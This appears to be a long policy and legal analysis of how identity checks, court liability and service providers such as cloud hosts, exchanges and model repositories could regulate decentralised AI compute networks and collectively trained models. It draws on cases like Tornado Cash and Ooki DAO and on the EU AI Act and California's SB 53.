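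Another design leaves the documents with outside issuers, such as banks or identity-checking companies. An issuer examines a person's passport and signs a digital credential stating that the owner of a certain key passed a check on a certain date. The network's software verifies the issuer's signature and confirms that the issuer hasn't cancelled the credential, without receiving the passport.

With outside issuers, entry can stay automatic because the software can accept everyone with a valid credential, but somebody still has to choose which issuers the network trusts. A banned person can get a credential from a careless issuer, and a network that trusts only American banks excludes most of the world. One person could also get credentials for several keys from different issuers, unless the issuers compared their records.

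This design protects a person's privacy less than it seems to. The issuer knows which person owns the key, and anyone can read the key's payments on a public blockchain. If the issuer's records leaked, outsiders could connect the person's name to the key's whole payment history.

Privacy-preserving credentials are designed to let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. An issuer checks a person's passport and signs a credential, which the person keeps private. Their software uses the credential to calculate a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "a trusted issuer has confirmed that I live outside the embargoed countries". The network can check the proof without seeing the information behind it.

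The same method can help a network keep out someone it has banned. The credential contains a secret number *s*, and the software combines it with the network's name *n*:

tag = H(*s*, *n*)

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The proof shows that the person calculated the tag from the secret in a valid credential. The same secret always gives the same tag on a given network, so a banned person can't return by making a new key. It gives different tags on different networks, so networks can't use the tags to track a person between them.

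The method depends on each person having only one secret. Two issuers who don't compare records could give the same person two secrets, and therefore two tags. An issuer that knows a person's secret can calculate their tag and recognise them, so a careful design hides the secret from the issuer.

Proving that someone isn't on a sanctions list is harder than proving that they are over 18. An age check compares two dates, but sanctions lists include aliases and different spellings of foreign names, and a human reviewer often has to look at partial matches. The issuer could do this work and sign a statement that the person wasn't on the list on a certain date. But the statement could go out of date whenever a government changed the list, so the person would need a new one regularly. For a company, the statement would also have to cover its owners.

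| | Operator holds documents | Outside issuer signs a credential | Credential proves one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the newcomer provides** | Documents to the operator | Documents to the issuer and a credential to the network | Documents to the issuer and a proof to the network |
| **What gets verified at entry** | Identity and any match on a list | The issuer's signature and whether the credential is still valid | That a valid credential supports the required statement |
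| **Who can revoke access** | The operator | The issuer, or the network by blocking the key | The issuer, or the network by blocking the tag |
| **What happens if the account is lent or sold** | The operator may notice a change and can find the registered owner | The issuer can name the registered owner but may not see who uses the key | The network can block the tag but may have no way to find the owner |

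None of these designs proves that the registered person is using the key. Issuers can repeat the check, and networks can ban the registered owner for the conduct of someone who borrows the key. Owners who have to risk a large deposit will also be more cautious about lending. But supplying GPUs takes little personal involvement once the machine is running, so a repeated check may only show that the owner still agrees to help. On Bittensor, an owner could share the hotkey and still control the money with the coldkey.

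A credential with a tag offers most of the benefit of an identity check for keeping cheats out of a network, without collecting names. It is less useful to a government investigating sanctions violations, which usually needs a name. Some designs let an issuer or a court recover the identity behind a proof, but participants then have to trust whoever holds that power.

### The dispute over identity requirements

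Supporters of identity checks can point out that many participants would obey the law if they could. The law may forbid an American provider on Akash to serve a sanctioned company, but the provider can't check a key against a list of names. A credential would let the provider refuse. Identity checks would therefore help honest participants comply even if they missed some front companies.

Identity checks would also help investigators. If an issuer held the name behind a key, investigators could trace a payment for suspicious work to the key's registered owner. Even if the owner had lent the key to someone else, they would be a witness or a suspect. The risk of exposure might also discourage people from lending keys.

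The same records create a privacy problem for law-abiding customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected to several parts of the 2024 proposal in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. To identify foreign customers, cloud companies would have had to ask Americans for proof of status too. They would also have had to keep foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, digital wallet addresses and login records for long periods. CDT argued that this might conflict with European data protection law, and that the AI training reports would have forced companies to give the government customer information that US law protects without a subpoena or other legal process.

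A thief who obtained such a file would learn who owned a wallet, roughly how much it held and where the owner lived. A passport number or birth date is also harder to replace than a key. Letting outside issuers hold the documents reduces the number of copies if many networks accept the same credential, but it also makes each issuer a more valuable target.

Some people would fail the check because they have no suitable documents. A refugee may have lost a passport, and a small group of researchers who share a server may not have registered a company. Privacy-preserving credentials don't solve this, because the issuer needs evidence before signing one. A network could accept other evidence, such as vouching by existing members, but attackers could vouch for one another.

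Nobody has yet run identity checks across a large open compute network and measured who stayed away, so the best evidence is an analogy with banking. Egan and Heim describe how American banks mostly failed to report large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing the law. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their money into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which Congress eventually made a crime. Criminals have also hidden behind shell companies, which is why modern checks include identifying a business's owners.

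This history is good evidence that penalties make companies carry out checks and that some customers then try to avoid them. It doesn't show how much money laundering the checks prevented, because a large increase in reports could come mostly from honest customers.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial companies worldwide spent $274.1 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. That figure covers much more than identity checks. Egan and Heim expect know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing to cost far less because they would affect few customers and a handful of rich companies. Open networks, by contrast, have many small providers. These providers would probably have to share issuers, since few individual GPU owners could afford to check documents themselves.

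A common objection to identity checks is that people who fail them will go elsewhere. Some commenters on Commerce's early plans warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies, and others thought skilled hackers would avoid verification. Banking has partly dealt with this problem through international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets 40 recommendations and publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards, so banks elsewhere are more suspicious of customers from those countries. No comparable system covers open compute networks.

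Switching networks is also harder for someone planning a large training run than for someone with one GPU, who can offer it on almost any network. A large run needs a rival network with enough machines whose owners will accept an unchecked organiser. Identity checks on organisers of large runs could therefore work even if many small networks refused to adopt them.

The banking example also depended on regulators knowing whom to punish. The Bank of Boston was a licensed company that could check who its customers were and refuse their money. On Akash, the people who write the market's software don't own the machines, and the machines' owners may know their customers only by their keys.

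## Whom the law can hold responsible

No single company runs an open compute network, but people write its software, hold its upgrade keys, start its training runs and own its machines. Courts have begun to decide when these people are liable for what strangers do on a network. The leading rulings concern finance, mostly cryptocurrency services, so they apply to AI training only by analogy. They also conflict, as some judges have looked at what anyone could still control and others at what the defendant chose to build.

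### What each party knows and can change

| Party | What it usually knows | What it can change | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the software | How the system works; misuse that victims or the press report | Future versions, and the running version if the author kept a way to update it | Stop maintaining the software, or add a control to the next version |
| Foundation | Its own spending and the large participants | Upgrades, if it holds the keys; grants; the official website | Approve or refuse an upgrade; stop paying developers |
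| Coordinator of a run | The model, the data and the total size of the run | Who takes part, whose work counts, and often whether to publish the weights | Stop the run, reject a key or hold back the weights |
| Validator | Keys, submitted work and scores | Which work earns credit | Reject a key; hand over records |
| Token holder who votes | Public proposals | Only what a vote covers, and only together with others | Pay damages |
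| Supplier of processors | Its own hardware and the renter's key; sometimes the program | Its own machine | Disconnect a customer; preserve logs; surrender hardware |

A court can order a party to do something, but this works only if the party can do it. A court can also punish a party for past actions, even if that party no longer controls anything.

Coordinators are usually the easiest to deal with in both ways, as Prime Intellect would have been during INTELLECT-2. A rental market has no comparable party. Akash's developers know nothing about a particular customer's job, and each supplier knows only about the part on its own machine. Some suppliers know even less, as in the networks Hu and Rong describe, where the hardware hides a running program from the machine's administrator.

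A foundation is normally a registered organisation with officers and a bank account, which makes it easier to sue than a loose group of programmers. How useful a court order would be depends on who holds the upgrade keys. If three people hold them and any two can approve a change, a court needs authority over at least two of them to force or block an upgrade.

### Sanctions against code that nobody controls

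The most important cases concern Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 Ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. Observers can easily match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person uses the pool, but the match is very hard to find when there are thousands of users.

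The developers could at first update the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 of the programs permanently unchangeable. Other parts could still be changed, including a register of "relayers", who pay a user's transaction fee so that the fee doesn't reveal who the user is. The developers also set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by token votes recorded on a blockchain. Its members could vote on new projects and optional features, but not on the pools.

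In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, citing North Korean hackers who had laundered stolen money through it. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). The main statute, from 1977, allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Willett, writing for three judges, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude other people from it. Nobody could exclude anyone from the fixed pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force. So the pools weren't property, and the Treasury had no power to block them.

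The Treasury answered that its regulations count "contracts" and "services" as property, but the judges replied that everything on the regulations' list was something a person could own. The Treasury also compared Tornado Cash to a patent holder, arguing that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. The judges found that any fees came from the changeable register of relayers, not from the pools.

The judges didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation the Treasury could sanction, and suggested that Congress might want to update the statute. The ruling covers only the fixed programs. Many DAOs keep some control over their networks, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning does not seem to protect them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

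The test of exclusion applies fairly directly to computing, and it puts very little of a network beyond the law's reach. A GPU is property because its owner can unplug it, and a supplier's staked tokens are property too. A program like the smart contract that coordinates Psyche would resemble the Tornado Cash pools only if nobody could update it. Bittensor's software doesn't resemble the pools, because some people hold keys to upgrade it. The weights of a published model are a harder case. A licence implies that somebody owns them, but the owner can't physically stop people who already have copies from running the model.

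*Van Loon* also gives developers a reason to give up control of a program. If they can still update it, for instance to fix a dangerous flaw, it may fall within the Treasury's power. But Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation requires DAOs to use contracts that they can amend.

### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

*Van Loon* concerned Tornado Cash's code, not its developers. A Dutch court had already convicted one of the three founders, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* summarizes the court's reasoning. The judges counted $1.2 billion in Ether from 36 thefts, and $2.2 billion by a looser method.

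Pertsev argued that he had built a privacy tool and had no technical means of preventing its abuse. The judges rejected both points. They held that Tornado Cash itself concealed the funds, as its founders had designed it to, and that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in. They also found that he knew about the laundering, because he belonged to chat groups that discussed the thefts, and that he had brushed off victims and investigators who contacted him. He kept developing the software until his arrest in August 2022.

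Giving up control over the pools therefore took them outside the American sanctions statute, but the Dutch judges treated the lack of controls as part of Pertsev's offence.

Dutch lawyers have criticised the judgment. Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* says the judges didn't adequately explain what Pertsev knew at the time of each act they held against him. Knowledge he gained in 2022 can't show what he intended when he gave up control of the pools in 2020, though it could still count against him for improvements he made later.

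Pertsev has appealed. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares him to the manufacturer of a getaway car and asks whether someone who can't change a program must answer forever for what others do with it. The court had not set a hearing date by mid-2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) from the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers like Pertsev. The moderator of the discussion where de Boer spoke hoped the hearing would be in 2027.

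American prosecutors charged another founder, Roman Storm, with three counts of conspiracy, for running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, laundering money and evading sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of the first, which carries up to five years in prison, and couldn't agree on the other two. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York argues that Storm and his partners created the core features, paid for important infrastructure, promoted the service and withdrew more than $12 million in profit, and that he carried on after the FBI had publicly linked one huge theft to North Korea.

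Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the verdict. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked the prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that it could be. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) reports that Storm's lawyers relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court case about an internet provider whose customers copied music illegally, to argue that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. Prosecutors replied that Storm had deployed and updated the software while collecting millions in fees. Failla didn't rule that day. Prosecutors had asked for an October retrial on the other two charges.

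The two sides also argued over whether a New York court should hear the case. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026), prosecutors pointed out that a cloud service used by Tornado Cash had an account with a Manhattan bank. If judges accept such links, the organisers of a training run could face trial in a place where none of them lives or has GPUs.

The distinction between creating and maintaining software matters for AI because training software goes out of date quickly. An author who publishes a method and moves on resembles someone who only created Tornado Cash. The startups behind collective training runs are more like Storm as prosecutors describe him, because they run servers, fix faults and recruit participants. But Storm's conviction depends on a statute about transmitting money without a licence, and transmitting gradients doesn't require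 one. Prosecutors would need a different offence for a training run, such as breaching sanctions or helping someone else commit a crime. Most such offences require proof of what the organiser knew or intended.

### Tests based on control over money

American financial rules draw a similar line between tools and services. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) explained in 2019 that whether its rules for money transmitters cover a digital wallet provider depends on who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the money. A company that holds customers' tokens and can send them anywhere is a money transmitter, but a programmer who supplies software that people use to move their own tokens generally isn't.

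The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, takes a broader approach in its 2021 guidance. It agrees that merely writing or selling software doesn't make someone a regulated business. But people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over a service may count as one even if the service looks decentralised. Governments can consider whether anyone profits from the service, can change its settings or has a continuing relationship with its users. Someone who falls outside FinCEN's test because they never hold users' money could still count as a regulated business under this guidance.

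The US Justice Department adopted a control test for some prosecutions in August 2025. Matthew Galeotti, a senior official, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. Fintech and Digital Assets' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (2025) reports that prosecutors will not bring new charges under Section 1960, the statute used against Storm, if the software is truly decentralised and only automates transactions between users, and if no third party has custody and control of users' assets. This includes even charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money.

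Alston & Bird (2025) connect the policy to FinCEN's guidance, which many developers had relied on but doesn't bind the department. The department can also change the policy. The Rage quotes Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, who objects that a policy of prosecutorial discretion leaves officials room to find other charges. Galeotti said the department would consider all of a person's conduct and services. Several months later, the department asked to try Storm again.

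Several bills would put the protection into law. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would stop regulators from treating developers and network operators as money transmitters unless they can move users' assets on their own. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in January 2026. The House had passed similar language in July 2025 as part of the CLARITY Act, a much larger bill on digital assets. A third bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would narrow Section 1960 itself. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that such language would weaken the law against unlicensed money transmitters. Congress had enacted none of the three bills by March 2026.

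These tests apply only to the payment side of a compute network. On Akash, software holds the tenant's deposit and pays the provider at an agreed rate. If no person can redirect that money, the software's developers would probably count as toolmakers under FinCEN's test. A rental company that holds its customers' tokens and pays suppliers for them is closer to a money transmitter.

Control over money is also a poor guide to control over computing. Covenant-72B's validator could keep a contributor's work out of the model without holding that contributor's tokens. Under the proposed bills, the validator's operator would count as a party without control, although it had more power over the model than anyone else in the round. The bills wouldn't protect the operator from AI law or sanctions law. But if a legislature copied their definition into a law about AI, that law would exempt some of the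 people best able to obey an order.

### Token holders who vote

Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading digital assets with borrowed money. Its founders had first run the platform through a company, then handed control to token holders, claiming this would put it beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the DAO in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform without checking its customers' identities.

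The DAO had no office to deliver the lawsuit to, so the CFTC sent it through the website's help chat and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. It also delivered the papers to the two founders, who held tokens. Four outside groups filed briefs, some objecting that token holders weren't an organisation that could be sued. The judge decided that the token holders formed an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose but no legal registration, and that the CFTC had notified it properly.

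Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, and the CFTC won by default in June 2023. According to the CFTC (2023), the judge imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent trading and registration bans. The judge also ordered the companies hosting the website or registering its domain name to help take it down. According to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, the judge found the CFTC's written case sufficient. Because no defendant challenged the evidence, the ruling is weaker authority than a contested one.

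The judge imposed the penalty on the DAO and didn't say what each voter owed. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as people who voted with their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from that approach. She argued that it would discourage people from taking part in governance, since token holders could avoid liability by never voting.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* raised the question of personal liability more directly. Lido pools people's Ether and earns rewards by helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, allowed the case to continue against the DAO as a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. He also allowed claims against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz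 and Dragonfly, as alleged partners. He dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't described enough involvement in running Lido. At this early stage, the judge was deciding only whether the claims would be sufficient if true.

Partnership law applies to people who run a business together for profit, whatever technology they use. On Gonka, the participants who do the most computing have the most votes over the rules. If a court treated the network as a partnership, creditors might pursue those participants first.

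Ordinary contributors to a training run have a better defence. Under California law, someone who shares a business's profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the money is payment for services. Covenant-72B's contributors received tokens according to the value of their work, much like contractors. Volunteers on INTELLECT-2 donated their computing, which looks even less like a business of their own. A run that gave its contributors votes and a share of the finished model's income would be closer to a partnership, and a contributor with one GPU might then owe far more than they could earn.

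### Validators, suppliers and what they can know

An Ethereum case shows how hard it can be to prosecute someone for exploiting a network's rules. Ethereum's validators take turns adding a block of transactions to the ledger. In April 2023 a validator run by two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had its turn. A relay, which passes blocks to validators, offered it a block containing automated traders' orders. The validator signed a block summary that contained false values, and the relay revealed the orders without checking those values. The brothers then built a different block that took about $25 million from the traders in 12 seconds.

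Prosecutors called this fraud, but a jury couldn't agree in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men a year later. *MIT Brothers Beat 'First Of Its Kind' $25M Crypto Heist Case* (Villani, 2026) reports that she concluded the government hadn't shown lies or deception. Fraud requires a false statement that matters, and the relay never checked the false values, so they had no effect on it. *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Clarke described Ethereum as a highly adversarial setting with no terms of use. She said she was judging whether the conduct was criminal, not whether it was moral.

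Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would help some cheats on compute networks more than others. A miner who finds a flaw in a subnet's scoring formula and earns tokens for useless work may not have made a false statement to anyone. A supplier who promises one model and secretly runs a cheaper one has made a false statement that leads the customer to pay. The same is true of a worker who sends a forged proof to INTELLECT-2's validator, because the validator does check proofs. A network could make more kinds of cheating punishable by publishing terms that participants must accept, but someone would then have to write the terms and bring complaints.

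Sanctions law is stricter on suppliers. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on Americans who deal with a sanctioned person even if they didn't know who it was, so an American supplier who knows a tenant only by a key could break the law without realising it. The Treasury considers the supplier's care and knowledge when it sets the penalty, and criminal charges require a wilful violation.

Willett noted that anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address without the recipient's consent, so sanctions on Tornado Cash could have made people liable for money they never asked for. Compute suppliers have more choice because they can decline a lease, even if they can't stop unwanted tokens from arriving.

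### A model trained by 70 strangers

AI laws attach duties to making and releasing a model, not to moving money. In a run like Covenant-72B, which uses 4.8×10²³ FLOP, a startup writes the training code, operates the validator and publishes the weights under an open licence, while about 70 strangers contribute computing power.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under their own name or trademark. A provider can be a person, a company or another "body", even if it offers the model for free. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. This run used nearly five times that much compute.

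The startup is the provider because it had the model developed and then released it under its own name. The 70 contributors helped develop the model but didn't place it on the market. In a similar case in the guidelines, a consortium has several people or organisations develop a model. The coordinator is then usually the provider, but depending on the facts, it may be the consortium itself.

Training the model took about one twenty-first of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and adds duties such as safety testing. Because the model's licence is open, its provider is also exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The provider would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The startup can supply that summary because it chose the data, whereas each contributor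 knows only about its own share.

The answer becomes less certain if the facts change:

- **No startup.** Token holders vote to begin a run, a smart contract coordinates it, and an unknown key uploads the weights. The word "body" might cover the token holders as a group, but neither the Act nor the guidelines mention DAOs. Hu and Rong argue that even the Act's open-source exemptions assume a provider whom regulators can identify.
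- **A contributor publishes first.** Every contributor to this run holds a full copy of the model, so one could release it under a new name before the startup does. That person helped to develop the model and put it on the market. The Act doesn't say how much of the development somebody must do to count as the developer.
- **Nobody sells anything.** The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. A startup that publishes a model to attract customers probably qualifies. It is unclear whether volunteers do, or contributors whose only income is newly issued tokens.

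Under the guidelines, another company that later modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 1.6×10²³ FLOP. Turning the model into a chatbot took Covenant only about 1% as much text as the main run, so an outsider doing similar fine-tuning would stay far below the threshold.

The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose fines. The startup could remove its own copy of the weights but couldn't recall the copies other people hold.

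California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This run used about 1/200 of that compute, so it has no "frontier developer" under the law.

Suppose the startup initiated a training run just above the threshold, and 70 strangers carried it out on their own machines. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who has used or intends to use computing power above the threshold. The startup meets the first condition. A court would have to decide whether it also "used" the computing power, since the contributors owned the machines and paid for the electricity. The word is more naturally read to include the startup, which decided what the machines computed. If a court instead found that only the contributors used the power, each would have used about 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP,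 and nobody would have used enough to be a frontier developer.

Even the first reading would have limited effect. SB 53 applies its strictest duties, and its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, only to developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A startup organising a collective run would probably earn far less. It would still have to publish some information about the model and report serious safety incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for small developers that fail to do so.

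| Party | EU AI Act, for the actual run | SB 53, for a run just above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that coordinates and publishes | Provider | Probably the frontier developer |
| Contributor | Not a provider unless it releases the model itself | Probably not a frontier developer |
| Independent validator | Probably not a provider | Unlikely to be one, as it didn't initiate the run |
| DAO with no company behind it | No clear answer | No clear answer |

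### Finding someone to blame and finding someone in control

People who think existing law is adequate can point out that investigators have almost always found someone to hold responsible. Ooki's founders handed their platform to token holders, but the CFTC still won a judgment that reached the companies hosting the website. Prosecutors found Tornado Cash's developers. The organisers of large training runs are even easier to find, because Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Covenant AI all announced their runs under their own names. They want investors, customers and credit for their research, which are harder to get anonymously.

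The opposing claim is that courts may hold the wrong person responsible. Hu and Rong give Tornado Cash as an example of the "governance vacuum", because a court could convict Pertsev but he couldn't change the pools. They also borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish. It describes how the human nearest to a partly automated system takes the blame for something they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

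This objection is strong against liability for small voters and individual contributors. Someone with 0.1% of a DAO's votes can't change its rules, and a contributor to a 70-person run may not know what the finished model can do. Holding such people liable for the whole group's conduct would mostly punish those who used their real names. The objection is weak against liability for a coordinator that can stop the run or a validator that can leave out a key.

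Authors who have deliberately given up control are harder to judge. If courts consider only the power they have left, an author can escape liability by publishing a dangerous system and then giving up control of it. Following the Dutch judges would instead require authors to anticipate future abuse, which may deter cautious people from publishing useful software at all. A fairer rule would judge authors by what they knew when they gave up control and anything they did afterwards to promote or improve the system. Under this rule, Pertsev could still be liable for his later work on Tornado Cash, but not for all the stolen funds that passed through its pools after he stopped.

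The most serious legal gap for AI is a training run without a named organiser. A government could close part of it by requiring every run above a certain size to name a responsible legal entity before it starts. Hu and Rong discuss a comparable proposal, the "Algorithmic Corporation", in which humans own a legal entity that AI systems operate. They object that suing the owners doesn't stop a system that the owners can't control. A training run still under way is different, because a legislature could make the power to halt it a condition of registration. Contributors could check the register before connecting their machines, so those who joined an unregistered run would have less reason to say they weren't warned.

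## Hosting, payment and publishing services

A regulator who can't find anyone in charge of an open network can still find the companies that sell services to its participants. Participants rent machines from cloud companies, trade tokens on exchanges and publish finished models in online repositories. These companies have offices, bank accounts and customer records. They can make a network much harder to use by refusing to serve its participants, but those participants can often switch to another company.

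| Service | Who runs it | What they can see | What they can refuse | How easily a participant can replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPU hosting** | Cloud companies and data centres | Account holder, payments, hours of use, size and destination of traffic | A machine | Easily for one gaming card; less easily for eight B200s |
| **Online storage** | Companies such as Cloudflare | Account holder, size and timing of uploads and downloads | An account | Easily, if the training software accepts another company's storage |
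| **Token exchange** | Trading companies | Legal identity, bank account, where tokens go | Buying, selling or withdrawing | Fairly easily for small sums |
| **Stablecoin** (a token meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar) | The company that issues it | Every transfer; names of direct customers only | Any movement of a balance | Easily before a freeze; not afterwards |
| **Block building** | A few specialist firms | Keys and amounts in each transaction | A place in their own blocks | Automatically, when another firm builds a block |
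| **Website or wallet** | Startups, foundations and volunteers | Internet address and key | Use of their own software | Easily for someone with technical skill |
| **Model repository** | Companies such as Hugging Face | Uploader's account, files, downloads | Publication | Easily, once anyone else has a copy |

### Where the machines stand

The projects have published little about where their machines were or who owned them. In the INTELLECT-1 report, Jaghouar and colleagues thank 26 contributors of computing power by name. At least five are recognisable organisations, including Hugging Face. Most of the others appear under online handles such as "kiteman" and "klee". Every node had eight H100s, so these people weren't using ordinary home computers.

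Home computers were more useful in INTELLECT-2, where outside workers only had to generate answers. Jaghouar and colleagues let these workers go at their own pace on varied hardware. Pluralis-8B also accepted gaming cards, though many of those cards were probably in servers.

Unchained reported that contributors to Covenant-72B used "commodity hardware", but Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to provide at least eight B200 GPUs, and some provided more. Even eight of the older H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens.

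The speed of the contributors' internet connections also suggests that they used data centres. The published compression settings imply that each update was about 2 gigabytes, so someone merging 17 updates had to download over 30 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second for each node, at which the downloads would take nearly nine minutes, but they report that the whole exchange took 70 seconds. The numbers roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a node's eight GPUs, which would give the node 4 gigabits per second, a speed that few home connections reach.

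It is less clear whether the contributors owned these machines. At the reported pace, the run would have taken about 80 days. Assuming a B200 rents for $4 an hour, renting eight for the whole run would have cost about $61,000, compared with at least $240,000 for buying them. Someone who joined to earn tokens for a few months had a good reason to rent, though a company with idle servers could have used its own.

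The network did not need this information because it rewarded participants only for their updates, according to the paper on its training method, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

### Tracing a key to a customer

On Bittensor, a contributor who rents eight B200 GPUs is identified only by a cryptographic key, but the cloud company has the contributor's account, payment method and usually a contract. A contributor who owns a server but keeps it in someone else's data centre also has a contract with that data centre. The network can therefore be open to anyone while most of its contributors are customers that a company can identify.

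The way Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates would have helped an investigator connect the two. Each contributor uploaded updates to their own storage space at Cloudflare, a large internet services company, and everyone on the network could see its location. An investigator could have followed these steps:

1. Find the storage location that belongs to a suspicious key.
2. Order Cloudflare to name the account holder and provide any records of the internet addresses that sent the uploads.
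3. Look up which cloud company controls those addresses.
4. Order that company to name the customer who was renting the machine.

None of these steps needs help from Bittensor or Covenant. They could still fail if Cloudflare kept no useful records, the customer used a false name, or the cloud company was in a country that ignored the order. A front company would also hide who was really paying.

Cloudflare could also have excluded a contributor by closing their account. The validator ignored late updates, so a contributor without working storage would have earned nothing until they found a replacement. Lidin and colleagues used Cloudflare because it distributes files quickly and contributors don't have to connect directly to one another. Other companies sell similar storage, but a contributor might not have been able to switch alone, because everyone else's software had to be able to download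 from the new location.

Hu and Rong argue that such pressure mostly moves activity elsewhere. An AI agent that loses its cloud hosting can move to a home computer or an open rental market. They compare this to Bitcoin miners, who moved to other countries after China banned mining in 2021. The argument is strong for a model small enough to run on a desktop computer, but weaker for someone who needs eight B200 GPUs for 80 days, because fewer companies have them and the next company will also want to know who is paying.

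### Buying tokens and cashing out

Many countries require token exchanges to check customers' identities. An exchange that sends tokens to a customer's key can link that key to a name. It can also refuse to sell tokens to the customer or buy them back.

Refusing to buy tokens back would hurt some suppliers more than refusing to sell them would hurt most renters. A renter who needs $50 of tokens can buy them from a friend, but a Covenant-72B contributor with a $61,000 cloud bill had to pay it in ordinary money unless the cloud company accepted tokens. Selling enough tokens privately to cover that bill takes longer and may bring a lower price. A supplier who owns their machine and has cheap electricity could wait for another buyer.

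If major exchanges stopped trading a network's token, every supplier's pay would probably lose value. Unchained attributes a 90% rise in the price of TAO in March 2026 to Covenant-72B's success, which shows how much suppliers' income can change with the market. Removing a token from exchanges can therefore weaken a network, but it is a poor way to exclude one person.

The issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can freeze the balance held by a particular key, even if its owner has never dealt with them. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) describes stablecoins as a layer of censorship beyond the choice of which transactions enter a block. A supplier can avoid this risk by taking payment in a token such as Bittensor's TAO, which has no issuing company that could freeze a single balance, although the people who control Bittensor's upgrades might be able to add a rule that allows it.

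### Websites and model repositories

Most people send messages to a blockchain through a website or a wallet, a program that stores their keys and signs messages for them. After the 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, its main websites went offline and major wallets blocked access or displayed warnings. Some companies that pass users' messages to blockchains refused to forward those meant for Tornado Cash. Cryptocurrency finance platforms also refused related transactions (Wang, Xiong and Knottenbelt, *Blockchain Transaction Censorship*).

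Tornado Cash's developers had already published the website's code, so anyone with some technical skill could run a copy. Blocking a website therefore stops casual users more reliably than determined ones. It is a weak measure against organisers of prohibited training runs, because organising such a run takes more skill than using a network without its website.

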